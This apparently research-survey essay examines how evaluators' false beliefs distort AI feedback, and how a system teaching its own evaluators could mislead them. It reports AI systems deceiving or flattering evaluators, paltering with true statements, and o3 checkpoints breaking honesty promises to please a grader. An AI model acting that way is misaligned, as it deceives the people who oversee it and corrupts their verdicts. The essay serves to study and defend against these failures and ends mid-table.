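Extra evidence about evaluators' beliefs would make the inference safer. Reddy and colleagues infer a person's mistaken idea of how a machine's controls work from tasks with a known goal, where an odd action can't be due to an odd goal. They then use that mistaken idea to work out what the person is trying to do, and carry it out under the real controls. This improved people's play in a game. A developer could similarly give evaluators a few practice cases with a stated goal, then use the beliefs these reveal to interpret their ordinary feedback.

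Asking people directly what they believe also helps, but may not be enough. In the experiment by Shaheen and colleagues, the messages about slippery ground affected feedback in ways that people's ratings of the risk did not capture. A developer who adjusted the feedback using only those ratings would have mistaken the rest of the effect for a preference.

### Showing evaluators what happens next

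Many false beliefs are wrong predictions, and a developer can avoid some of them by showing evaluators the outcome before they judge. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this hindsight simulation. It argues that ordinary RLHF rewards a system for making people expect a good outcome, which is often easier than producing one.

They tested the method with chat assistants that helped people shop, choose a restaurant or pick an online course. In each setting the assistant knew the details of three options, and the customer had to ask about them. Training on the shopping task went like this:

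1. A simulated customer who needs, say, a television with 8K resolution talks to the assistant and decides whether to buy.
2. A world model, which is a model that predicts what will happen, supplies the outcome, such as the customer finding that the television isn't 8K.
3. An evaluator who knows the outcomes compares two such interactions, and the developer trains the assistant on the choices.

Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. After training on immediate feedback with a standard reinforcement learning method, one assistant earned a satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average score was −0.71. Training with hindsight instead lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised the average score to 0.18. Users of the restaurant and course assistants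 were also more satisfied but worse off with immediate feedback than with hindsight.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use shopping assistants trained in the two ways:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
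| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

This is good evidence that the assistant trained with hindsight served real people better. It is weaker evidence about human evaluators, because a language model played the evaluator during training. People might ignore or doubt a simulated outcome in ways the language model did not.

### When the simulated outcome is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight helps even if the outcomes come from the system's own world model. The world model may be wrong about what a product is like, but it makes its prediction without access to the conversation, so the assistant can't improve the outcome by describing the product dishonestly.

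They tested this by replacing the large world model with the small model they were training. Customers' average score fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback. But the outcomes were simple because the world model mostly had to determine whether a product met a stated requirement. The small model was less accurate, but they did not test a world model that consistently favours one product.

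Suppose a working television is worth +1 and a faulty one −1. Brand X fails 40% of the time, but the world model predicts 5%. Brand Y fails 20% of the time, as the world model predicts. The evaluator will see average outcomes of 0.9 for X and 0.6 for Y, but the true averages are 0.2 and 0.6. Training will favour statements that get customers to buy X, which could include lies about Y. Although the assistant can't change the world model's errors, it can steer customers towards choices where those errors favour it.

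The mathematical argument for hindsight doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the evaluator and the system share a model of how the world works. It shows that feedback approaches the ideal as evaluators see further ahead. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the unseen future could add at most 18 to the difference between two options with no hindsight, 6.3 after ten steps, and 0.09 after fifty. Those figures only help if the simulated steps are accurate, and predictions usually get worse the further ahead they go. Evaluators would also miss a security flaw that no one exploits during the simulation, however realistic the simulation was.

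A world model from a separate source would make it less likely that the system and the evaluator share a mistake. Developers could also compare a sample of simulated outcomes with real ones, especially for choices the system has started to recommend more often.

### What each method needs, and when to teach

| | What the developer must know | Main cost | Does it change the evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|
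| Belief modelling | What evaluators believed in each case, and which features matter to them | Measuring beliefs and finding varied cases | No |
| Joint inference | How the system really works, and how people turn beliefs and values into ratings | More feedback and computation | No |
| Hindsight simulation | What is likely to happen after each decision | Building and checking a world model | It tells them about this case but may leave their general picture alone |
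| Teaching | The misconception and the correct explanation | Evaluators' time, with reminders and updates | Yes |

For training, an advantage of leaving evaluators' beliefs alone is that the developer has less opportunity to influence what evaluators want. Hindsight simulation seems the most practical of the three alternatives to teaching where outcomes are easy to predict, because it is the only one that researchers have used to train language models and then tested with people. Belief modelling is more suitable where a developer can measure a specific belief, such as how many files an evaluator thinks an agent read.

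Methods that infer false beliefs can also make teaching more efficient. Gong and Zhang point out that the simplest use of an inferred false belief is to tell the person about it. Reddy and colleagues cite educational games that infer a student's mistaken beliefs and use them to choose hints. If evaluators never notice a kind of flaw, the developer has to teach them to recognise at least some examples before belief modelling can work.

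Teaching remains necessary when evaluators have to decide whether to deploy a system. In training, a developer can reinterpret a rating and use the result to fit a reward function. But if a review panel votes against releasing an agent because its members misunderstand the agent's logs, the developer can't count the vote as a yes because a better-informed panel would have approved. The developer would then be making the decision instead of the panel. Simulated outcomes could help the panel with particular cases, but its members also need an accurate general picture of the agent, because after release the agent will face situations that no one simulated.

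## When the system being judged does the teaching

An agent could answer questions from the review panel deciding whether to release it. The writer of a refutation text has to guess what readers believe, but a chat system can ask each evaluator what they expect, find the misconception behind the answer and explain again if they object. After an update, the developer could also give the system its latest test results and have it revise its lessons the same day. It would need those results because a system's own account of how it works can be wrong, as Claude's explanation of how it adds numbers showed.

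The obvious objection to having an AI system teach its own evaluators is that the system would benefit from a favourable verdict. How serious this is depends on how well AI systems can change people's beliefs, whether training would favour misleading lessons, and whether a developer can separate the teaching from the verdict.

### How well AI can change beliefs

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) is the best-known evidence that dialogue with AI can correct false beliefs. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo replied with counter-evidence tailored to what each person had written. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the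 AI's claims true and none false.

The study's main finding still looks sound, although the study has since needed correction. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error added stray rows to the public data. The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September 2026 cover 2,044 people and still show a reduction of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

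An evaluator who misunderstands an AI agent is probably less attached to the mistake than a conspiracy theorist is to a conspiracy theory, so a dialogue might work at least as well for them. But GPT-4 Turbo had nothing to gain from what people believed about the moon landings, and it could draw on a large public record, whereas the developer of a new system holds most of the evidence about its failures.

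A teacher with a stake in the outcome can also use dialogue to persuade. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models try to change the political opinions of 76,977 people in Britain. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. For one model, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

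The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The most effective instruction was to provide plenty of facts and evidence, but it reduced one GPT-4o version's share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model on earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, and used it to choose from at least 12 possible replies at each turn. For open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The loss of accuracy was small, but this experiment is the closest to rewarding an AI system for the judgment it gets from the people it teaches.

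False claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of claims mattered more, and models that made more claims also made more mistakes. A teacher rewarded for persuasion could therefore become less accurate even if its false claims didn't help convince anyone.

Evaluators may not notice when the system teaching them is unreliable. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss a series of five reasoning questions with an AI adviser. Some advisers had argued for the right answer in every earlier conversation and others for the wrong one. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable adviser persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%.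 Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and an adviser's record made no reliable difference. Evaluators who learn about a system only from the system also lack that feedback.

### How approval can reward a false belief

Suppose a system fails on 20% of its tasks and its score is the share of its work that evaluators approve. Evaluators who expect few failures check less carefully, so those who expect a 5% failure rate catch a quarter of the failures, while those who expect 20% catch three quarters.

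| For every 100 tasks | Evaluators expect 5% failures | Evaluators expect 20% failures |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 20 | 20 |
| Failures caught | 5 | 15 |
| Tasks approved | 95 | 85 |
| Score | 0.95 | 0.85 |

The work is the same in both columns, but the false belief raises the score by 0.10. If the system also teaches the evaluators, and the developer trains it on their approval, training will favour lessons that make people expect 5%. The system's lessons will vary, and training will strengthen whatever came before the higher scores, even if the system has no plan to deceive anyone.

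A system judged by well-informed evaluators would have to cut its failures from 20% to about 6.7% to raise its score as much as the false belief does. The false belief also reduces the gain from fixing failures. Fixing four failures in every 100 tasks adds 0.03 to the score if evaluators catch three quarters of failures, but only 0.01 if they catch a quarter.

Experience will not correct the belief either. If evaluators expect a 5% failure rate and catch only a quarter of the 20 real failures in 100 tasks, they will find five, as they expected.

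These catch rates are invented, and the incentive depends on people catching fewer failures when they expect fewer. Evaluators might instead judge work against their expectations, and someone promised near-perfection would then mark each failure more harshly. In that case, training would favour lessons that understated the system's abilities. Either way, the system would be rewarded for teaching a false belief whenever that belief led to more approval than the truth did.

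In 2024, Wen and colleagues presented evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead evaluators. That evidence remains disputed, but its critics in ICLR Blogposts say the incentive to mislead has affected products trained on users' feedback.

### Misleading people with true statements

Even if a developer tried to remove the incentive by penalising every false statement in a lesson, the system could still choose which true statements to make. Suppose half of its tasks are short and half are long, and it fails on 5% of the short ones and 35% of the long ones, which gives the same 20% overall. A lesson could include the sentence "In tests on short tasks, the system failed only 5% of the time" and then move on to another subject. A fact-checker would pass that sentence, but many evaluators would then expect the system to fail on about 5% of all tasks, which would give it most of the benefit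 of lying.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested how much an instruction to be truthful helps. They had GPT-4o argue for conspiracy theories that people were unsure about, roughly 90% of which were false. Without the instruction, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. With an instruction to "always use accurate and truthful arguments", it rose by only 4.55 points, partly because the model argued for the theory in only 85% of conversations.

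The rule was clearly worthwhile, but it didn't remove the effect. The 5.9% of claims that were still false could explain some of what remained. But belief also rose by about 5 points in the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues call this "paltering", which means using true statements to create a false impression.

People's opinions of the AI were a poor guide to its honesty. In the first two of the four studies, people who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory rated the AI's arguments as stronger and more informative than did people who had heard the case against one. Across all four studies, however, the ratings favoured the AI that argued against the theories, at least in conversations where the models followed their instructions. A developer therefore shouldn't rely on evaluators' ratings of a lesson to find out whether it misled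 them.

In those experiments, the researchers had told the AI to promote false theories, but a more ordinary goal can also slant what a model writes. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gave 12 language models (some were the same model with and without extended reasoning) three favourable and three adverse facts about a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product. Each model wrote one neutral summary and one on behalf of an institution that wanted, for example, more customers.

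To serve the institution's goal, the models moved favourable facts forward and changed the wording, for instance by describing a maximum cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900". They hardly ever left out adverse facts. The change in wording was the largest effect in all 12 models. The study did not measure what readers concluded, so we can't tell from it how much harm such changes do. It does show that a checklist of facts a lesson must include would miss the most common kind of slant.

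### When the score depends on a person who can change

A flattering lesson is a form of feedback tampering, in which a system raises its score by changing the evaluator or the feedback rather than by doing better. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, explain why common training methods can reward this. Most methods assume that a person has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues let it depend on the person's "cognitive state", θ, which includes their beliefs, preferences and emotions, and which the system's actions can change. If the person scores each step as they see it at the time, the system's total is

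Σ R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1),

where s_t is the situation at step t, a_t is the system's action, s_t+1 is the situation that follows and θt is the person's state at that step.

In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. He dislikes them at first and scores them at −100, but once they have turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he scores them at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, the system scores highest over five steps by showing them every time, for a total of −100 + 4 × 100 = 300. By the end Bob approves of this, though he would have been appalled at the start.

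The natural fix is to score every step by Bob's original state. That protects him if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he already believes in them, the system will keep showing them to him, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". An evaluator who starts out overrating a system would create a similar problem, because scoring by their original belief would not reward the system for correcting that belief.

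Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found problems with all of them. Some rewarded influence that people might not want, and others were so cautious that doing nothing was often the best policy. We can't tell from the mathematics alone which of Bob's states should count, because a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable.

This problem is smaller when a briefing teaches only facts. The formula gives no reason to prefer an evaluator who expects the system to fail 20% of the time over one who expects 5%, but anyone can run the system and count the failures. Values can't be tested this way, and a lesson about failures may also change how much an evaluator cares about them.

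### Systems that learn to follow the grader

Carroll and colleagues show what training rewards, but a trained system may not pursue those rewards in new situations. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) tested whether models do what they believe will be rewarded by their grader (the automated process that scores their work), even against the wishes of users or developers. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that developed its abilities but included no safety training.

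They made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

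| Share of attempts in which the model broke its promise | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Documents said the grader rewarded honesty | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so a test with a grader that obviously rewarded honesty would have made it look like an improvement. Later versions also tended to side with the grader more on harmless matters of coding style, while their responses to conflicts between other authorities changed little.

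This is good evidence that training can make a model more responsive to what it thinks its grader rewards, but only indirect evidence about teaching, because the models had no opportunity to change the grader's beliefs. The trend also varied between tasks, and the versions tested were unfinished. Højmark and colleagues warn that models can recognise tests like these and choose answers that make them look well behaved, so a reassuring result would be hard to trust. A developer would be unwise to assume that a system trained heavily on graders' scores will teach those graders impartially.

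### Keeping the teacher apart from the verdict

The most direct safeguard is to keep evaluators' verdicts from affecting the system's training as a teacher. A developer could train the system on evaluators' judgments of its tasks but leave its lessons out of the training data. In the worked example, training would then not reward a lesson that made people expect a 5% failure rate.

If the same model does the tasks and the teaching, however, a habit of pleasing graders could carry over from one to the other. The developer can also bring the incentive back by accident, for example by trying five versions of a lesson and keeping the one that leads to the most approvals. That selects for flattery even though no model has learned from the verdicts.

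Using a different model as the teacher reduces the risk of carry-over, and a model from another company would reduce it further. But this teacher would have only the information someone gave it about the system. If that information came from the system's own reports, the teacher could repeat their mistakes. The experiment by Giannouris and colleagues shows that a short instruction about an institution's goal can slant a model's summary, so a separate teacher will not be impartial if a developer seeking approval writes its instructions.

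A separate teacher could instead correct the system's lesson afterwards. In the experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, a second conversation that rebutted the AI's false claims left people believing the conspiracy theory less than they had at the start. But participants had the second conversation immediately, and they learned that the AI had misled them. Rebutting a false claim is also easier than noticing what a truthful lesson left out. A human critic might be less persuasive than the system, since *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found AI more persuasive than a group of elite debaters that included four world champions.

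Another safeguard is to finalize the teaching material before judging starts. A system that teaches during a review could learn which failures an evaluator had noticed and explain them away, or draw attention away from the kind of work the evaluator will judge next. With fixed material, every evaluator gets the same lesson, and someone can check it beforehand. But the lesson can't be tailored to an evaluator's particular misconception, and tailoring was the main reason to let the system teach. A reasonable compromise would be to let a chat system answer questions during the lesson, using only approved test results, and switch it off before judging begins. Fixed material can still be slanted from the start, and it needs replacing after every update to the system being judged.

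Developers could also warn evaluators that the system teaching them has an interest in how they judge it. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a warning, a few sentences long, that an AI may have instructions to persuade people and may present information selectively. One version also told people which side the AI was arguing for. Such a warning is easy to add, but an evaluator who reads it still won't know what the lesson left out.

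### Rewarding the teacher for accurate predictions

These safeguards remove a bad incentive but don't give the teacher a good one. A developer could add one by rewarding the teacher when evaluators predict the system's behaviour correctly. After the lesson, evaluators would estimate the probability p that the system will fail on each task. The developer would score each estimate by its squared error, which is (p − 1)² if the system fails and p² if it succeeds. The teacher would earn a higher reward for a lower average error.

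If a system fails on 20% of tasks and evaluators predict the same probability of failure, p, for every task, their average squared error is 0.8 × p² + 0.2 × (p − 1)². Evaluators who always say 5% get 0.1825, and those who always say 20% get 0.16, the lowest possible with a single figure for all tasks. A system graded on this error scores worse if it teaches evaluators that it fails less often than it does. It also scores worse if it leaves out the long tasks, because evaluators can predict better if they know where the failures occur. If the evaluators also see the results, they get the outside feedback that people needed in the experiment by Jones and colleagues to tell a good adviser from a bad one.

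But a system that teaches people about itself can also earn this reward by becoming easier to predict. Suppose it fails on two thirds of its long tasks, which make up 30% of its work, and never fails on shorter ones. If it teaches evaluators this honestly, their average error will be about 0.067 at best, because no one can tell which long tasks will fail. If the system gave up on every long task, evaluators could predict its behaviour perfectly and the error would be zero, but it would complete 70% of its work instead of 80%. A system that failed at every task would also be perfectly predictable, so it would get the same score for teaching.

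The developer can prevent this by keeping the system's behaviour fixed and using the prediction score to train only a separate teacher. Someone other than the teacher should choose the test tasks, or the lesson may cover only what is on the test. The results used to score predictions must come from logs or other direct checks, because evaluators who miss most failures would otherwise confirm their own predictions.

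Rare disasters need separate treatment. If a system does something catastrophic once in 1,000 tasks, evaluators who think this never happens will have an average error only 0.000001 higher than those who know the true rate. The teacher would therefore gain almost nothing by mentioning the danger, although it might be the most important fact for a panel deciding whether to release the system. A developer could add many more test tasks of the kind where the disaster occurs, but only for dangers someone already knows about.

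## Where teaching evaluators becomes manipulation

A prediction test can show that a lesson gave evaluators an accurate picture of a system, but not whether the lesson also changed what they care about, or whether they would object if they learned how the developer chose what to include. Both concerns are about manipulation, which philosophers define in several ways. Developers are probably most tempted to give a briefing in which every statement is true but some relevant facts are missing, and whether that counts as manipulation depends on the definition.

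### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about how it affects a person's reasoning. One common idea is that it bypasses reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of subliminal advertising, which would do this if it worked as well as people imagine. But much of what people call manipulation relies on the victim's reasoning. A salesperson who exaggerates a car's advantages expects the customer to weigh them up. Some philosophers therefore think that manipulation makes reasoning go wrong. Moti Gorin, for example, describes it as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons".

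Robert Noggle proposed a different account in 1996, which treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. In his view, beliefs, desires and emotions have standards, and a manipulator tries to make another person fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it is fixed on something that matters little to the choice at hand. A briefing could therefore trick evaluators without giving them any false beliefs, by getting them to think mostly about a trivial fault. Supporters of this account disagree about whose standards count. Noggle used the manipulator's own, so someone manipulates only if they try to cause a state they themselves consider faulty. Others ask whether the resulting belief or emotion really is faulty.

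*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) argues that manipulation is "hidden influence". Persuasion appeals openly to a person's power to decide, and coercion takes away the acceptable options. Manipulation exploits a person's weaknesses to steer their decision without their noticing, and it can work without giving them a false belief. In one of the paper's examples, Uber told drivers who tried to stop work that they were $10 away from making $330. The message may well have been true, but it used people's preoccupation with goals to keep them driving.

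Manipulation doesn't always require secrecy, because people usually notice nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure. Some philosophers therefore also count pressure that falls short of coercion as manipulation. If a company stops sending work to paid online evaluators who disagree with it, the others will feel pressure to agree, even though no one has hidden anything from them.

### Four marks for AI systems

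These accounts assume a human manipulator, who has aims and knows something about them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, look for features that researchers could identify in a machine, and suggest four:

- Incentive. Changing a person's beliefs, preferences or behaviour would raise the system's reward in training. In a diagram of causes and effects, a path would run from the system's actions through the person to the reward.
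- Intent. We can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. One possible test is to change how people respond and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence.
- Covertness. The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm. The person is worse off than they would have been without the system's action.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues do not combine these into a definition, because each has problems. A system may never learn to act on an incentive, and one with no incentive could still manipulate someone by chance. Asking people whether a system influenced them may prompt them to say yes, so the researchers suggest measuring covertness indirectly, by how poorly people understand the system. This measure is circular for evaluators, because much of what they understand about the system comes from the briefing. A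 slanted briefing could leave them confident that they understand the system.

Harm is also a difficult test to apply because it requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Comparing people with their original state is simplest, but it would make any change look harmful, including the correction of a misconception. Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss comparing people with how they would have changed naturally, without the system. Even that comparison can miss the main danger in evaluation, because when an evaluator wrongly approves an unsafe agent, the harm may fall entirely on the people who later use it.

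### When every statement is true

Take the system that fails on 5% of short tasks and 35% of long ones, and suppose that its developer's briefing reports only the first figure. The accounts differ on whether this is manipulation:

| Account | Verdict on the briefing | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Not manipulation, because evaluators reason from the figure they receive | Counting influence that makes reasoning worse |
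| Trickery | Manipulation, if the writer expects evaluators to apply the 5% to all tasks | A writer who sincerely thinks that 5% gives the right impression, if the writer's own standards count |
| Hidden influence | Manipulation, if evaluators can't easily discover the omission | A clear note that the briefing leaves out long tasks |
| Four marks | Suspicious, because approval rewards the omission and evaluators don't see it | Evidence about intent and harm |

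The most difficult case is a developer who sincerely believes the system is safe. Suppose an agent once deleted a customer's files in a test, and the developer traced this to a fault in the test software. The developer leaves the incident out of the briefing because evaluators might give it too much weight. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, calls this "rational manipulation" and defines it by five conditions:

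1. The persuader wants someone to accept a conclusion.
2. The persuader believes that the conclusion is true and justified.
3. The persuader knows a true fact that the other person might take as important evidence against it.
4. The persuader deliberately leaves the fact out, for fear that it would mislead.
5. The other person has no compelling reason to expect this.

Breakey argues that rational manipulation is usually wrong even when the conclusion is true, because the persuader takes over a judgment that belongs to someone else. It also fails what he calls a "sunlight test", since it works only if the other person doesn't know about it. The resulting belief is also fragile, because evaluators who later hear about the deleted files from a journalist may stop trusting the rest of the briefing, including the parts that were right.

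Breakey doesn't require persuaders to mention everything. They can put their strongest evidence first and, if time is short, leave out weaker points. But lack of time no longer excuses an omission once they have had a good opportunity to mention the missing fact, and putting that fact in the fine print to keep people from noticing it still counts as suppression.

The fifth condition gives developers a possible defence. A developer could label its briefing as its own case for approval and leave evaluators to allow for its one-sidedness. People expect a salesperson to present one side, and courts tell jurors that the rules keep some kinds of evidence from them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that is hidden from the user, but it is well known that developers want approval.

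This defence is weak if the evaluators have no other source of information. Knowing that a briefing is one-sided doesn't tell them what is missing. Breakey discusses a doctor who wants a patient to accept a treatment but also needs the patient's informed consent. The patient can therefore reasonably expect to hear anything relevant. A developer who asks for an independent verdict is in much the same position as that doctor. And a developer who omits a fact because it rightly counts against the system can't justify the omission as preventing a mistake.

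A developer might also slant a briefing for a good cause, for instance by exaggerating the dangers to make evaluators careful. Many philosophers accept that a good enough cause, such as getting a terrorist to reveal where a bomb is, can justify manipulation. But here it would defeat the purpose of asking evaluators for their judgment, because their answers would mostly reflect how frightening the briefing was.

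### Four briefings, with the charge and the defence

A full list of known failures is the easiest briefing to defend, because evaluators can check each item and draw their own conclusions. But the arrangement of a list can mislead. If a developer lists 300 failures in the order it found them, the time an agent erased a database may be number 212, where evaluators could overlook it. Evaluators also need to know the number of attempts, since a system that fails 300 times in 1,000 tasks is very different from one that fails 300 times in a million. The list may even change what evaluators care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the worry that nutrition labels lead people to choose food for health rather than taste, and a long list of safety failures could similarly distract evaluators from how useful the system is.

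These are reasons to write the list well rather than withhold it. The developer can put the most serious failures first and give failure rates alongside success rates. It should also explain who looked for failures and where, because evaluators may otherwise assume the list is complete.

A single video of safe driving is harder to defend because it shows so little, even if the footage is genuine and the car is safe. A car that crashes on one drive in 100 will produce a clean video 99% of the time, and a car that crashes on one in ten will do so 90% of the time. If the drive was chosen at random, the safer car is only 1.1 times as likely to produce a clean video. If the developer looked through many drives for a good one, the video is almost no evidence, because either car would have supplied it. Vivid material isn't always manipulative, though. Graphic warnings about texting at the wheel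 can be legitimate even if they tell drivers nothing new.

Yet opposite videos led people to different judgments in the driving study by Dandekar and colleagues. Under the trickery account, the fault is giving one drive more attention than it deserves. Under the hidden-influence account, the fault is that evaluators know they watched a video but not how someone chose it. Whether or not the video shows a crash, a developer could answer both charges by showing a random sample of drives instead, or by presenting the one drive as an illustration and stating the crash rate beside it.

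Training people to follow the preference model that an algorithm assumes raises a different problem, because the training may contain no claims about the system. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues defend their experiments by arguing that these change only how people express their values, not the values themselves. They cite work that treats human feedback as a kind of survey, where wording and layout always affect the answers. On this view, teaching a rule for comparing clips is like explaining a questionnaire's scale. They also suggest collecting judgments under more than one rule. Judging by points shows that winning a lottery is better than losing, and judging by decisions shows that buying the ticket was a mistake, so a developer learns more from both than from either alone.

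The objection to teaching evaluators a rule is that it may exclude something people care about. For example, evaluators who learned to count only the points within a clip had to ignore what would happen next. The experiments also can't show that people's own values stay the same, because the researchers told everyone which outcomes earned points. But participants at least knew they were learning a rule and could tell the researchers what they thought of it. Rewording the question was less open, because people who read the new wording couldn't know that the researchers chose it to move answers in a certain direction.

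The training seems legitimate if the evaluators know they are applying someone else's rule and the developer describes the results that way. Presenting the labels as people's preferences would be misleading.

The last case is a reassuring account of the system's character, such as "Our assistant is honest and cares about the people it works with." The developer may believe this, and could defend it as a summary of thousands of tests. People often predict one another's behaviour from character, so the description might help evaluators predict the system's behaviour.

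But if the panel's job is to decide whether the assistant is honest, the briefing has given them the answer. They can't check the claim that it "cares" the way they can check a failure rate, and the sentence may make them feel secure enough to check less. It could also give them a misconception about what kind of thing the system is. Even a sincere writer can be at fault. The philosopher Michael Klenk argues that people can manipulate others without intending to mislead them, if they don't care whether their influence gives others good reasons. A better briefing would replace the description with the evidence for it, for example that the assistant admitted its mistake in 940 of 1,000 tests where it could have hidden one. Evaluators could then ask how the tests worked and decide for themselves whether to call that honesty.

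### What the judgment is for

Whether a developer may teach evaluators its own rule also depends on why it wants their judgment. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that evaluators can have.

Evaluators in the role of extension stand in for the developer, who doesn't have time to judge every case. They try to answer as the developer would, and the developer can overrule them. Coyne's main example is OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT. The researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they preferred evaluators who agreed with them at least 75% of the time.

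Evaluators serve as evidence when they tell the developer something it doesn't already know. This may be a fact, such as whether a medical dose is correct, or a community's opinion, such as whether people find a joke offensive. A developer that ignores reliable evaluators in this role is making a mistake about the evidence. Coyne puts Anthropic's early RLHF work in this category because its researchers mostly let evaluators decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

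Evaluators acting as authorities have a right to settle the question, whether or not it has a correct answer. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". No single evaluator has this right, but a random or representative group might, if the developer has agreed to be bound by its decisions. This argument is less secure than the other two, since many people would deny that a random sample of the public can have authority over anyone who didn't choose it.

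Coyne uses the roles to work out how developers should select evaluators, word their instructions and check their answers. Testing evaluators against the developer's own answers makes sense for extension, for example, but it defeats the purpose of asking what a community thinks. The roles have similar consequences for a briefing:

| Role | What a briefing can teach | What would spoil the judgment |
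|---|---|---|
| Extension | The developer's standards, with worked examples | Presenting the results as independent opinions |
| Evidence about facts | How to inspect the system, where it fails, and relevant expertise | Hinting at the answer the developer expects |
| Evidence about a community's views | What the question means and, in some cases, facts about the system | Teaching people how to weigh one value against another |
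| Authority | Facts, including those that count against the developer, and the limits of the decision | Teaching values, or removing people who disagree |

A developer who wants to know what a community thinks has to decide whether that means its current views or the views its members would hold with better information. If most of the public believes that chat assistants remember everything, correcting that belief in evaluators makes them less representative of the public. The correction is a mistake when the developer wants to predict how people will react to a product next month, but it is necessary for learning what people would choose if they understood the product.

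Whether a lesson is acceptable therefore depends on the evaluators' role. Training people to follow an assumed preference model is acceptable for extension, where evaluators apply the developer's standards anyway. It would be wrong for a representative panel deciding how cautious a car should be, because the panel must itself decide how much the future matters. Coyne says that extension and authority are flatly inconsistent, since choosing people for agreement and coaching them with worked examples removes the independence that authority needs. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. A jury is supposed to find the truth, but its verdict also has authority because of how the court selected the jurors, and a panel that decides whether to release a system could work similarly.

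Problems arise when a developer uses evaluators in one role and advertises them in another. Coyne calls this "misattribution" and warns that it can shift responsibility for harm away from the people who made the decision. A developer might teach evaluators its own standard of safety, drop those who don't apply it, and then announce that independent evaluators found the system safe. The developer could be open and truthful with the evaluators at each step and still mislead everyone else with the announcement.

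Coyne recommends dividing evaluation into separate questions and choosing the evaluators' role for each. Developers could use extension for an assistant's tone, evidence for factual accuracy and authority for political controversies. This seems right for briefings too, although people will disagree about which role suits a question. Coyne gives the public authority over whether an assistant should state who won the 2020 US election, while accepting that who won is a matter of fact.

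### If asking a question creates the preference

This assumes that evaluators already have opinions for a briefing to respect or distort. Some psychologists think that people often form their preferences while answering, so wording, order and layout help determine their answers. If so, an evaluator has no uninfluenced opinion to protect, and a developer might conclude that one influence is as good as another.

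*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tests how firmly evaluators hold their choices. Wu asked 50 people on Prolific to compare 20 pairs of AI answers each and explain some of their choices. For four of the pairs, the page that asked for an explanation showed the answer they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." People pointed out the switch in only 9% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 never did.

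One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. After the switch, the page showed an answer that called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

But the explanations show that failing to object is not the same as changing one's mind:

| What the explanation referred to | Share of switched cases |
|---|---|
| The switch itself | 9% |
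| The answer the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
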